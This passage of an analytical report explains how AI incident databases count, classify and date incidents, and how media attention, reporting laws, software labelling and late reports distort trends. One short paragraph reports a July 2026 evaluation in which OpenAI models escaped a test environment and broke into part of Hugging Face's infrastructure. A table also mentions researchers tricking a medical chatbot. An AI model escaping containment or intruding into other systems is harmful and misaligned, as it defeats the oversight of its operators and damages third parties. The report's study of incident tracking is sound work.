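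Limited editor time can hide a real increase in submitted incidents. Suppose AIID's editors can process 400 new incidents a year, and the number of qualifying incidents that people submit doubles from 350 to 700. The published total would rise only 14%, from 350 to 400. Once the editors are working at full capacity, the total depends on their working hours rather than on the number of submissions. A database could reveal this by publishing its backlog along with its count.

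### What companies report about themselves

The company that runs an AI system often knows about a failure before anyone else does, but disclosure can bring lawsuits, fines and bad publicity. Allmendinger and colleagues checked how often companies reported incidents in the documents they must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the 1,901 matched incidents, the companies reported 33, or 1.7%.

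The companies didn't necessarily conceal the other 98%. The filings are for investors, and a harm that is serious for its victim may be too small to affect the finances of a company like Alphabet. A company may also have acknowledged an incident in a blog post or told a regulator. However, all 1,901 incidents were already in a public database. The sample therefore excludes failures that a company detected and kept to itself, and the 1.7% can't be used to estimate how many of those exist.

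AIID's attempt to collect companies' own accounts has had little success. Since 2023 its editors have tagged reports that contain an official response from the developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues examined the 163 tagged reports and found that 97% did not meet AIID's own definition of such a response. Many recorded what victims, parents or politicians had done, and others only quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist, often to blame somebody else. The few proper responses included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that started posting racist messages within a day of its release. In all the cases with a proper response, the failure was already public and the company could hardly have denied it.

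When products are compared by recorded harm, a company that publishes information can look worse than competitors that don't. For example, OpenAI's figure for users who show signs of suicidal thoughts is the basis for one of the two composite records that inflated AIID's harm count for 2025. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Google had not released a comparable figure for Gemini as of May 2026.

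Companies sometimes have a reason to emphasise AI's role instead. One of AIM's incidents from October 2026 is Barclays' plan to cut about 5,000 jobs, which the entry attributes mainly to greater use of AI. Barclays may well be right about the cause, but a company that needs to save money has a motive to present job cuts as technological progress, and AIM's software works only from news coverage.

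### What the reporting laws require

Mandatory reporting could make the record less dependent on journalists and on companies' goodwill. Mengesha and colleagues identified three laws that require reports of AI incidents in particular, and as of May 2026 they knew of no other jurisdiction that mandated such reports. (Some sectors have rules of their own, such as the US requirement to report crashes of driverless cars.)

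| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | Most duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
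| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same events as in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |

None of these laws requires companies to make their reports public. In the EU, reports under the two articles go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. They also criticise the EU's definition of a serious incident for excluding many harms that most people would consider serious. The two American laws are narrower still, and none of the earlier examples, from the blocked ambulance to the fabricated citations, would come close to meeting their thresholds.

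Incident reports under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act could eventually cover harms that journalists tend to miss. The article applies only to high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring. But lawmakers have delayed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament adopted a package of changes to the Act in June 2026, which Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers mostly cosmetic and a way for Brussels to buy more time. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, the rules for most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act will now apply from 2 December 2027. Few Article 73 reports are likely before then.

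An incident in July 2026 tested the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

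In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission receives the incident reports, but it evidently wants more information than it has received so far. If it has to ask for the number of incidents, outsiders can't expect to find that number in a public database.

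### How a new duty would break a series

For now, the laws should have little direct effect on public totals because the reports stay with the authorities. That would change if a government published them. For example, a database might record 400 incidents a year from the news. If a regulator then began publishing 150 reports a year, 50 of them about incidents the news had already covered, the database's total would rise by 25% to 500, even if harm did not change.

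The duty might also make companies more careful. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that fewer people were hurt at US mines after the law required mining companies to tell investors about their safety records. If the duty reduced AI harms by 10%, the database would contain 360 incidents from the news and another 90 found only in the regulator's reports. Its total would rise from 400 to 450 even though harms had fallen.

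A database can prevent this confusion by recording the kind of source through which each incident was first found. An analyst could then plot one line for incidents found in the news, which would correctly fall from 400 to 360, and a second line that starts when the law takes effect. It is reasonable to add the two counts to get a given year's total, but not to compare that total with those from years before the law.

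Confidential reporting could instead lower the public count. *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* (2025) describes a website that the American non-profit MITRE opened in April 2025, where companies can confidentially report attacks on their AI systems. This could help security teams learn from one another. But if some companies report there rather than publishing an account, AIID and AIM will record fewer attacks even as security teams learn about more.

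### Dividing incidents by the volume of AI news

Incident counts depend heavily on media attention, so one possible adjustment is to divide them by the amount of AI news. The OECD offers this as a chart option in AIM, which shows incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI events in the news. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

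The correction works only if news about harm and other AI news grow together for the same reason and nothing else drives either of them. In the following invented cases, the first year has 10,000 AI news events, 400 of which are incidents, a share of 4%.

| What happens in year two | AI news events | Incidents | Share | Change in share | True change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers double their coverage of every AI topic | 20,000 | 800 | 4.0% | None | None |
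| Product launches and funding rounds double the news | 20,000 | 400 | 2.0% | − 50% | None |
| Harm doubles, having caused 20% of AI news in year one | 12,000 | 800 | 6.7% | + 67% | + 100% |
| Harm doubles, having caused 80% of AI news in year one | 18,000 | 800 | 4.4% | + 11% | + 100% |

In the first case the correction is exactly right, and the raw count would wrongly show that harm had doubled. In the second, the raw count is right, and the corrected figure shows an improvement that didn't happen. An investment boom could therefore make AI look safer just by increasing business coverage of it.

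The last two cases show how the correction can remove a real increase. A serious harm leads to further news events, such as lawsuits, hearings, new policies and statements by the company. These all add to the denominator. If harm grows by a factor of *g*, and harm caused a share *s* of AI news in the first year, then the corrected figure grows by:

*g / (1 + s × (g − 1))*

This assumes that other AI news stays constant and that each harm leads to as much news as before. The corrected figure grows by almost the full *g* when harm causes hardly any of the news (*s* close to 0), but barely changes when harm causes nearly all of it (*s* close to 1), however fast harm is growing.

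Leaving all harm-related stories out of the denominator solves this problem. In the third case, there are 8,000 other news events in both years, so the ratio of incidents to other news doubles from 5% to 10%, as it should. But a boom in product launches would still lower the ratio. Moving reporters from product reviews to court cases would raise it, because the reporters would find more incidents even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

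The OECD's share could therefore have fallen whether AI systems were causing less harm, the same amount or more. The fall also doesn't show that AI has become safer to use, because the share is calculated from news events rather than miles driven or conversations held. Duplicate entries from long-running stories make the share harder to interpret, since they can add to both the incidents and the total.

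A more direct method is to measure what share of a known set of harms the media reports. Where the law requires companies to report every crash of a driverless car, an analyst can check what share of those crashes also appears in an incident database. If the share rose from 40% in one year to 60% in a later one, a crash became 1.5 times as likely to be recorded, and the analyst could divide the later year's count in the database by 1.5 to make the two years comparable. This correction would apply only to driverless cars, because journalists may have become more interested in crashes and less interested in biased credit scores over the same period.

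## How definitions and categories change the totals

After a report reaches a database, an editor or a program decides whether to include the event, which category of harm it belongs to and how severe the harm was. The decision to include an event changes the total. The category changes only how the total is divided, and the severity rating changes how many incidents count as serious.

Suppose police arrest a man after a false facial recognition match and release him the next morning. AIID would include the case. One coder might file it under discrimination because the software makes more errors on faces like his, and another might file it under unreliable software. They might also disagree about whether a night in a cell is a minor harm or a serious violation of his rights. A claim that "serious discrimination by AI" is rising depends on these decisions about inclusion, category and severity.

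### Four borderline events

Atherton and McGregor give AIID's editors a test with five questions. Is there a specific event? Can the editor identify an AI system? Did it help to cause the harm? Was there harm or near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience? Is the evidence adequate? The OECD definition of an incident has no place for near harm, so some events end up in different columns:

| Event | AIID | OECD |
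|---|---|---|
| A driverless car runs a red light, and a cyclist brakes just in time | Incident | Hazard |
| Researchers in a laboratory trick a medical chatbot into revealing made-up patient records | Issue | Hazard |
| A chatbot goes down for three hours, and thousands of users complain | Outside scope | Outside scope |
| A fake video of a candidate taking a bribe circulates, and the candidate complains to the election authority | Incident | Probably an incident |

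If ten events of each kind happened in a year, AIID would record 20 incidents, while the OECD's rules would give ten incidents and 20 hazards. Someone who quoted all of AIM's entries would report 30. If near misses then doubled, AIID's total would rise to 30, but the OECD's incident total would stay at ten.

Small changes in the facts can change how each event is classified. Paeth and colleagues cite AIID's Incident 8, about Uber's autonomous cars running red lights, as a near harm. If the car's own emergency brake had prevented the collision, AIID's editors would usually leave the event out. The laboratory trick becomes an incident when an attacker uses it to steal real patients' records. The outage counts as an incident under both definitions if it interrupts emergency care, but Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to treat thousands of complaints as a substitute for harm.

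The political deepfake is the hardest to classify. AIID's guide includes reputational and political harm, but the OECD's list doesn't, so a coder using the OECD's list has to decide whether the video violated someone's rights or harmed a community. AIID's editors exclude most political memes, attack images and ordinary campaign material made with AI, unless a source documents a harmful consequence.

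AIAAIC's scope is even wider. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) examined six of its records from 2024 and found three that might not be incidents under other definitions. Two concerned companies that trained AI models on other people's images or videos, and the third concerned scientific journals that published papers with AI-written introductions. The OECD's current definition includes breaches of intellectual property law, so the two training cases could qualify if the companies broke that law.

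The threshold for harm also affects the totals, because minor harms are so common. AIID counts a corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension as an incident. Suppose people submit 400 clear incidents and 600 doubtful ones in a year. If editors accept all the clear ones and 10% of the doubtful ones, the total is 460. If they accept 20% of the doubtful ones, the total is 520, which is 13% higher for the same submissions.

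### How AIM separates incidents from hazards

AIM's software processes about 1,000 AI-related news events each day. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Both models work from a summary of each event. They then classify the event's articles from their full text, and each event gets the most common label among its articles.

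In the OECD's example, the models first label an event an incident, but AIM lists it as a hazard because two of its three articles describe one. This could happen even if someone was hurt. Suppose a driverless bus injures a pedestrian. The local newspaper reports the injury, while two national newspapers mention it briefly in articles about whether such buses could one day cause a disaster. AIM would list the event as a hazard, because two of the three articles focus on a possible future harm.

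A majority vote across articles corrects some labeling mistakes. If the models label each article correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority label from three articles is right about 90% of the time. But the same models read all three articles, which often repeat the same facts, so the mistakes probably aren't independent and the real gain is smaller.

The vote also makes the incident total depend on how newspapers cover accidents. If they start to publish more commentary about future dangers alongside each accident, some incidents will be counted as hazards instead. An analyst who sees incidents fall and hazards rise by a similar number should therefore read a sample of the new hazards before concluding that AI has become safer.

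### The break in November 2024

Before November 2024, AIM used an older kind of classifier that searched for sentences linking two named things, such as Tesla and Autopilot, to an AI incident, according to the OECD's notes on Event Registry. It was probably worse at detecting events when the articles named neither a company nor a product.

The definition was different too. It covered "deviations from expected performance", so the three-hour chatbot outage could have qualified. But it applied only to "unexpected or unintended" events, so a strict reading excludes a deepfake whose maker intended the harm.

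The old method also treated "hazard" as the lowest of four severity levels, below non-physical harm, serious injury and death. In tests, the software chose the correct level 76% of the time and the correct type of harm only 57% of the time. Even a correct rating could mislead, because all psychological, financial and reputational harm shared one level, so a family that lost its home because of a faulty algorithm would have ranked below a person with a broken leg.

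Until the OECD finishes relabelling its older records, AIM's series will contain labels from both methods, and totals for past years may change between downloads. The current method has also changed since November 2024. It now uses o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025, to write summaries and assign harm types and severity.

An analyst can check for a break in several ways:

- Download the data on two dates and compare the totals for the same past months. If they differ by more than a few late additions, relabelling is the likely cause.
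- Plot AIM's monthly totals beside AIID's. A sudden jump in AIM alone at the changeover suggests a change of method, while a jump in both suggests a change in events or news coverage.
- Compare the shares of hazards and of each harm type before and after the changeover.
- Run both methods on the same month of news.

Running both methods on the same month's news is the clearest way to measure how much the change of method affects the count. Suppose AIM had 300 entries for October 2024 under the old method and 420 for December under the new one, an increase of 40%. If the new method finds 390 entries in October's news, the change of method accounts for a rise of 30%, from 300 to 390. The remaining rise, from 390 to 420, is about 8%.

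### Three sets of labels for AIID

AIID's editors decide which incidents to include, and other groups have added their own classifications. The best known are a harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker.

| | CSET | GMF | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | What harm occurred, and to whom? | Why did the technology fail? | What risk, cause and severity does the incident involve? |
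| Coder | Two people per incident | People with technical knowledge | A language model |
| Incidents covered | Nearly 300 by June 2024 | 188 in 2024 | 1,600 |
| Check on the labels | Peer review and random quality checks | Written reasons and quotations from reports | Pilot comparison with experts on 10 incidents |

According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, CSET's annotators record whether tangible harm occurred, whether an AI system was involved, whether its behaviour can be linked to the harm, and whether someone could in principle identify the victim. They use these answers to assign a harm level. They also record whether the event was a test and whether it took place in controlled conditions, so users can exclude laboratory demonstrations from a count.

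Paeth and colleagues report that clearer definitions and examples reduced but didn't remove the differences between annotators, partly because their cultural and personal experiences differ. The paper gives no agreement score. CSET has stopped annotating, so its labels can't be used to track how harms have changed since mid-2024.

GMF covers the causes of incidents. Its annotators record a system's goal, its technology and the technical failure, and mark each as "known" or "potential". An analyst can therefore report a range: if 30 incidents have a known failure of image recognition and 20 more have a potential one, the count is between 30 and 50. GMF is less useful for scams and deepfakes because the technology often works as intended.

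The MIT tracker covers far more incidents because software classifies them. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced the tool as a proof of concept, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?* reports that it covers 1,600 incidents. The tool rates severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the pilot comparison between the software and experts on ten incidents, with one from each of seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common. Ten incidents are too few to establish how accurate the software is. Even a perfect score would not have been enough, because software that is right only 74% of the time would match the experts on all ten incidents in about one such test in 20.

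The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident timeline* nevertheless shows the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rising every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share involving unreliable or incapable systems fell. The repository's *Timeline*, which seems to be an older version of the page, also lists false or misleading information among the rising categories, but *Incident timeline* doesn't. New incidents or new labels for old ones could explain the difference. The fraud trend is more convincing because it appears on both pages and fits Booth's figures on malicious use.

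### How well coders agree

The simplest measure of agreement between two coders is the percentage of incidents they label the same way. This percentage can overstate how well they agree when a category is rare. Suppose two coders each label ten of 100 incidents as fraud, but only five of those incidents are the same. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither labels as fraud, so their agreement is 90%. If each had chosen ten incidents at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 of the 100.

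Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

In the example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, far below the 1 of perfect agreement.

Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 assign each of their 9,001 incidents to one of 24 risk types, and had the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently code a tenth of them. Agreement on risk type, measured by kappa, was between 0.88 and 0.90 over three runs. It was lower for some other labels, including where the harm arose (0.73 to 0.80) and which organisation deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84).

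These are good scores, but they leave room for error in small categories. If chance agreement on risk type was about 10%, a kappa of 0.89 means the models agreed on roughly 90% of incidents. The category of the other 10% would depend on which model did the coding. Two models from the same company may also share mistakes, which would raise kappa without making the labels more accurate. The researchers' comparison with a human coder helps rule this out, but it covered only 100 incidents, or about four per risk type.

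A coding rule can also produce a misleading trend even when all coders agree on how to apply it. In Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook, a fake political video counts as disinformation if a campaign, state or named group produced or spread it. A single fake with no identified source counts as false or misleading information. The researchers group disinformation with "social system harms" and misleading information with "system failures". If journalists traced more fakes to their source, system failures could therefore appear to fall and social harms to rise, even if the number of fake videos stayed the same.

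The number of categories also affects the findings. When the researchers sorted risks into 24 types, companies' stock-market filings did not disclose the relevant risk for 98% of social system harms. When they merged the 24 types into seven broad domains, the figure fell to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then also counted as a warning about damage to public information.

### False positives in rare categories

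Software that rarely makes mistakes can still badly overcount a rare category. Suppose 20 of 1,000 incidents involve a particular harm, and the software detects 90% of them but wrongly applies the label to 2% of the others. It would count about 38 incidents, nearly twice the true number.

| | Incidents | Labelled by the software |
|---|---|---|
| Harm present | 20 | 18 |
| Harm absent | 980 | About 20 |
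| Total | 1,000 | About 38 |

The software reports almost twice the true number, and more than half of its labels are wrong. In the MIT tracker's *Timeline*, incidents at the "unacceptable" risk level of the EU's AI Act are a category of about this size, and reached 4% of the total in 2025. If the software had the error rates in this example, a true share of about 2% would produce that figure.

False positives also distort trends. If the database doubles to 2,000 incidents but still contains only 20 true cases, the software will report about 58, a rise of roughly 50%. If the database stays at 1,000 and the true cases double to 40, it will report about 55. An analyst could easily mistake growth in the database for a rise in true cases, or the reverse.

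The count can be corrected if both error rates are known:

*true cases = (labelled cases − false-positive rate × all incidents) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)*

Here that gives (38 − 20) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 20. But the estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. The same 38 labels imply about 31 true cases if the rate is 1%, and about nine if it is 3%. Measuring a 2% rate to within one percentage point takes a sample of about 750 incidents without the harm. It is much easier for a person to read the 38 labelled records and remove the mistakes. The resulting count of 18 still omits the two missed cases, but it is close to the true total.

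The same problem affects admission to AIM, since the great majority of the 1,000 news events it screens each day are irrelevant. If the software wrongly accepted 0.5% of the irrelevant ones, it would add about five false entries a day. The OECD gives two figures for AIM's daily intake, 10 and 30, so these errors would make up between a sixth and a half of new entries.

This is also why the old classifier's 89% precision may not describe AIM's actual records. Precision depends on how many of the test examples are real incidents, and the developers chose that mix themselves. They also chose non-incidents that resembled incidents, which made the test harder than classifying ordinary news. These two choices affect precision in opposite directions, and only checking a sample of published entries could show which effect was larger.

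### Why one study found 600 labour incidents and 57

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched two databases on 1 August 2024 for incidents involving workers and found 600 in AIM and 57 in AIID. Much of this tenfold gap comes from differences in labelling rather than coverage.

AIM's software had automatically labelled incidents whose affected stakeholders included "workers", but AIID had no such label. Ledford therefore searched AIID's 721 incidents for terms such as "hiring", "workplace" and "worker death", and sorted the 126 matches by hand. All six matches for "scheduling" concerned labour, but only 11 of the 33 matches for "compensation" did.

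Ledford kept only incidents in which AI had already contributed to harm or risk for people at work. By contrast, 35% of AIM's 600 entries, or about 210, were future threats. The gap shrinks as the two counts become more alike:

| Comparison | AIM | AIID | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 600 | 57 | 10.5 |
| Without AIM's future threats | 390 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Also using all of AIID's keyword matches | 390 | 126 | 3.1 |

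Labels could therefore account for up to about two thirds of the tenfold ratio. The last row probably overstates AIID's count, because many of the matches have little to do with work. But AIM's label is also broad, since it includes employees under pressure to build AI systems, whereas Ledford excluded AI companies' internal management.

Mistakes by AIM's software may not have changed the total much. In the OECD's tests of the old method, 69% of the labels for affected groups were correct, and the software found 66% of the labels it should have assigned. If the same rates applied to workers, about 414 of the 600 entries would be correct and another 213 would be missing. The true number would be about 627, close to the 600 listed, even though nearly a third of the listed entries would be wrong.

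The remaining gap comes from AIM's larger collection, its duplicates and differences in what the two searches covered. AIM's 600 entries covered only the United States from January 2023 to August 2024, while the 57 came from AIID's whole collection. Restricting AIID to the same country and period would widen the gap again. Neither number is a good estimate of how often AI harms workers.

### Company totals that change without a new event

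AIID keeps a shared list of companies, people, products and groups, and one company can appear on it under several names. When an editor merges two names, the software moves all the incidents to the remaining name. Suppose "Acme" has 40 incidents and "Acme Inc." has 25, and five of these incidents list both names. After the merge, Acme's total rises from 40 to 60, although the number of incidents in AIID hasn't changed.

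Merging two names can easily change a ranking. When Agarwal and Nene counted the companies and groups that had deployed the systems in AIID's incidents in 2024, Tesla came first with 39 and Facebook second with 36. If AIID had listed four other incidents under "Meta", the name Facebook's parent company adopted in 2021, merging the two names would have put Facebook first.

"Unknown" came fourth, with 23 incidents. Atherton and McGregor now ask editors to replace these entries with a description such as "scammers", if the sources support it, or to remove them. This will also change the ranking.

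AIID's merge tool suggests pairs with similar names, but an editor has to check that they refer to the same organisation. The guide forbids merging a parent company with a subsidiary, so Google and Waymo remain separate even though Alphabet owns both. Anyone who wants a total for Alphabet has to combine their incidents, count shared ones once, and decide how to treat companies that changed owners. Allmendinger and colleagues assigned each incident to the company that owned the brand or subsidiary at the time.

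### Keeping categories comparable

A fixed codebook reduces differences in labeling between coders and between years. Allmendinger and colleagues published theirs as instructions that anyone can give to a language model. The model must support every label with an exact quotation from the source, and a label is void if the quotation isn't in the source. This makes mistakes easier to detect, although the model can still quote accurately and choose the wrong category.

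New kinds of harm will eventually require new coding rules. The database's maintainers should then recode the whole series and keep the old labels beside the new ones. Software makes this practical, but replacing the language model that assigns the labels can change them even if the codebook stays the same. Running the old and new models on the same sample would measure the difference.

Agarwal and Nene recommend regular audits to check whether incidents meet the definition and are in the right category. As with duplicates, an audit should sample early and recent years separately. Common taxonomies and data fields would also help people compare databases. In 2024, AIID and AIAAIC had only six fields in common, and severity of harm was not one of them.

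Dated snapshots let an analyst distinguish newly added incidents from reclassified ones. AIID publishes a copy of its database every week, and Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date of the copy they use. Suppose a January snapshot lists 120 fraud incidents for 2025 and a June snapshot lists 150. By comparing incident IDs, the analyst might find that editors had added 18 incidents and moved 12 existing ones from another category. Only the 18 new incidents would increase the database's total for 2025.

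## Dating incidents and allowing for late reports

A yearly total also depends on which date editors use to assign each incident to a year. A harm may begin long before anyone reports it, and the lawsuit and the database entry may follow years later. Even if editors always used the date the harm began, the latest months of a chart would lack incidents that nobody has reported yet.

### AIID's order of preference

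Atherton and McGregor tell editors to keep an incident's date separate from the day an editor learned of it, the publication dates of later articles and the day the editor created the record. They rank the dates an editor may use:

| Order | Date | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harmful event | The day a robotaxi hit a cyclist |
| 2 | The first harm in an ongoing episode | The earliest documented discriminatory decision |
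| 3 | The earliest identifiable event in a bounded series | The first transfer in a scam campaign |
| 4 | A lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation | The day rejected applicants sued, if nobody knows when the rejections began |
| 5 | The first public report of the harm | A newspaper's first article |
| 6 | The publication of the source used to set up the record | Last resort |

An editor who uses a lawsuit's date for lack of a better one should explain why in a note. If a class action reveals a harm that had been going on for years, the filing date should not replace an earlier documented start. When a court filing contains a fabricated citation, the filing is itself the harmful event, so its date takes priority.

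The other two databases use different dates. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, AIAAIC lists when an incident occurred, sometimes only to the month or year, and AIM lists the publication date of a news report. A harm that began in 2022 and reached the news in 2024 could therefore count towards 2022 in AIID and 2024 in AIM.

### One slow harm in four different years

In this invented case, a landlord's screening software wrongly rejects tenants for years:

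| Date | Event | Year it counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | The software wrongly rejects its first applicant | 2021 |
| June 2023 | A local newspaper reports several rejections | 2023 |
| February 2024 | Rejected applicants sue the landlord | 2024 |
| January 2025 | An editor creates a record in AIID | 2025 |

If the lawsuit documents the first rejection, the editor should date the incident to November 2021. If no source dates any of the rejections, following the order of precedence literally gives February 2024, because a lawsuit ranks above a first public report. That can't be the start date, since the newspaper had described the harm eight months earlier. Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook avoids the problem by letting a coder record June 2023 with the label "no later than".

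New evidence can change the incident's date again. If the landlord's emails come out in court and reveal a wrongful rejection in August 2020, the editor should update the date. This moves one incident from the 2021 count to the 2020 count and leaves AIID's overall total the same.

The choice of date can also affect a study's findings. Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with company filings, first dating each incident by the start of harm. When they used the date in the database instead, another 106 incidents appeared to have come after a warning to investors, because filings made between the two dates now counted as warnings. Their main results held under either date.

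Vague dates cause a smaller distortion. When Allmendinger and colleagues know only the year of an incident, they date it 1 January, and they warn that this raises their first-quarter counts. Suppose 100 incidents are spread evenly over a year and 20 of them, also spread evenly, have no recorded month. Dating those 20 to 1 January would put 40 incidents in the first quarter and 20 in each of the others. Charts by month or quarter should show incidents without a recorded month separately.

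### How long incidents take to appear

Allmendinger and colleagues found a start date for 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents. Where they knew both dates, the record date (the date under which a database lists the incident) was a median of 117 days after the harm began. The middle half of the delays ranged from 5 to 485 days, so a quarter of the delays were about 16 months or longer.

Delays this long make the most recent counts too low in any chart that dates incidents by when the harm began. Suppose the harms that began on each day of the past two years will eventually lead to 100 records, and each incident enters the database on its record date. The chart would then show 75 records for the day 485 days ago and 50 for the day 117 days ago. That looks like a fall of a third in about a year, although the rate of harm has not changed. If harm had instead grown by half over that year, the chart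 would show 75 records for both days.

In a chart by entry date, late reports don't change the counts for past months, because each report is counted in the month it was entered. But the chart measures when editors added entries, so a harm from 2021 can appear as part of this year's rise.

### Why past totals keep changing

Late reports also raise the totals for years that have already ended. Stanford HAI publishes AIID's yearly figures each spring in its AI Index. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gave 123 incidents for 2023. *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) gave 233 for 2024, a rise of 56.4%, which implies that the 2023 total had grown to about 149, about 21% more than first published.

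| Edition | Total for the year before | Total for the newest year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 93 (implied) | 123 | 32% |
| 2025 | About 149 (implied) | 233 | 56% |
| 2026 | 233 | 362 | 55% |

The 56% growth reported in the 2025 edition is probably too low, because it compares the first published total for 2024 with a 2023 total that included an extra year of late reports. Comparing the first published total for each year gives growth of 89%, from 123 to 233.

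Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) again gives 233 incidents for 2024, although it says in a footnote that AIID keeps updating past years. If the institute reused the old figure, its 55% growth figure compares two first published totals. On that basis growth slowed from 89% to 55%, but a reader of the headline figures, 56% and 55%, would think it had held steady. If AIID's total for 2024 was still 233, the 55% is the same kind of comparison as the previous year's 56%.

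Republishing the series adds another delay. Our World in Data took its figures from the AI Index in April 2025 and expected to update them in May 2026, so its chart could be more than a year behind AIID. Merging duplicates, correcting dates and relabelling old entries also change past totals.

### The standard correction

Analysts can estimate how many incidents are still to come if they know how long reports usually take. Let *N* be the number of incidents from a given day that will eventually reach the database, and *F* the share of them that normally arrives within the time since then. The number recorded so far, *n*, should be about *N × F*. Rearranging gives the correction:

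*estimated final number = number recorded so far / share expected by now*

By definition, half of the incidents have arrived after the median delay. If a database holds 60 incidents that began 117 days ago, the estimate is 60 / 0.5, or 120. The lower and upper quarters of the delays give two more points:

| Time since harm began | Share expected by now | Estimate if 60 are recorded | Range from chance alone |
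|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 25% | 240 | 186 to 294 |
| 117 days | 50% | 120 | 98 to 142 |
| 485 days | 75% | 80 | 70 to 90 |

To correct a whole month, an analyst can apply the share for each day, or use the middle of the month as an approximation.

The ranges in the last column allow for luck. After 117 days, each incident is as likely as not to have a record, like a coin that lands on heads. Out of 120 coins, 60 heads is the most likely result, but 98 or 142 coins could also plausibly produce 60. The standard error of the estimate is roughly:

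*√(n × (1 − F)) / F*

With 60 incidents and a share of 0.5, the estimate is 120 and its standard error is √30 / 0.5, or about 11. Two standard errors on either side give a range of 98 to 142.

The true range is wider because the share of incidents reported within 117 days is an estimate. If that share is 40%, the final count is 150, with a range up to 180. If it is 60%, the final count is 100, with a range down to about 84. A fair summary is about 120 incidents, probably between 85 and 180. Incidents are also reported in groups when one investigation reveals several at once, so chance affects the count more than it would if each incident were reported independently.

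The correction is least useful for the most recent weeks. Ten reported incidents that began five days ago give an estimate of 40, with a range of about 18 to 62, even before allowing for uncertainty about the share of incidents reported so far. It is better to leave the chart blank for such recent dates.

Even a perfect correction estimates only how many incidents the database will eventually contain. It adds nothing for harms that nobody ever reports.

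### What breaks the correction

**Measured delays are too short.** An incident that began 100 days ago can be in the data only if its report took 100 days or less. Slower reports from the same period are still missing, so recent incidents make delays look shorter than they are. Suppose 100 incidents begin each year, and 50 reach the database in the same year, 30 in the next and 20 in the year after that. At the end of year three, the database contains:

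| Harm began in | Recorded the same year | Recorded one year later | Recorded two years later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Year two | 50 | 30 | Still to come | 80 |
| Year three | 50 | Still to come | Still to come | 50 |

Of the 230 incidents recorded so far, 150 (65%) were reported in the year they began. Dividing the 50 incidents recorded for year three by 0.65 to allow for late reports gives an estimate of 77, well below the true total of 100.

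The solution is to compare each year's count after the same amount of reporting time. The combined count for years one and two grew from 100 incidents to 160 during their second year of reporting, a factor of 1.6. Year one's count then grew from 80 to 100 during its third, a factor of 1.25. Multiplying year three's count of 50 by both factors gives an estimate of 100 incidents.

Allmendinger and colleagues' figure of 117 days probably has this bias towards short delays, since their incidents run up to September 2026. But placing vague start dates on the first day of the month or year makes delays look longer. It's unclear which effect is larger.

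**Some harms take longer to surface than others.** Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, who apply a correction of this kind to AIID, report a mean delay of 170 days for autonomous vehicles and a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021. (A few very late reports can raise a mean a lot, so the typical gap may be smaller than these figures suggest.)

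Suppose the 60 incidents known after 117 days are 55 deepfakes and five cases of biased hiring. If 95% of deepfakes but only 10% of hiring cases become known that quickly, the final numbers should be about 58 and 50. Applying a single share of 50% to both types would predict 110 deepfakes and ten hiring cases. The totals, 108 and 120, are fairly close, but the single share leaves out about 40 of the 45 hiring cases still to come. Correcting each type separately is better in principle, although five hiring cases are too few for a precise estimate. The range within two standard errors of 50 is about eight to 92.

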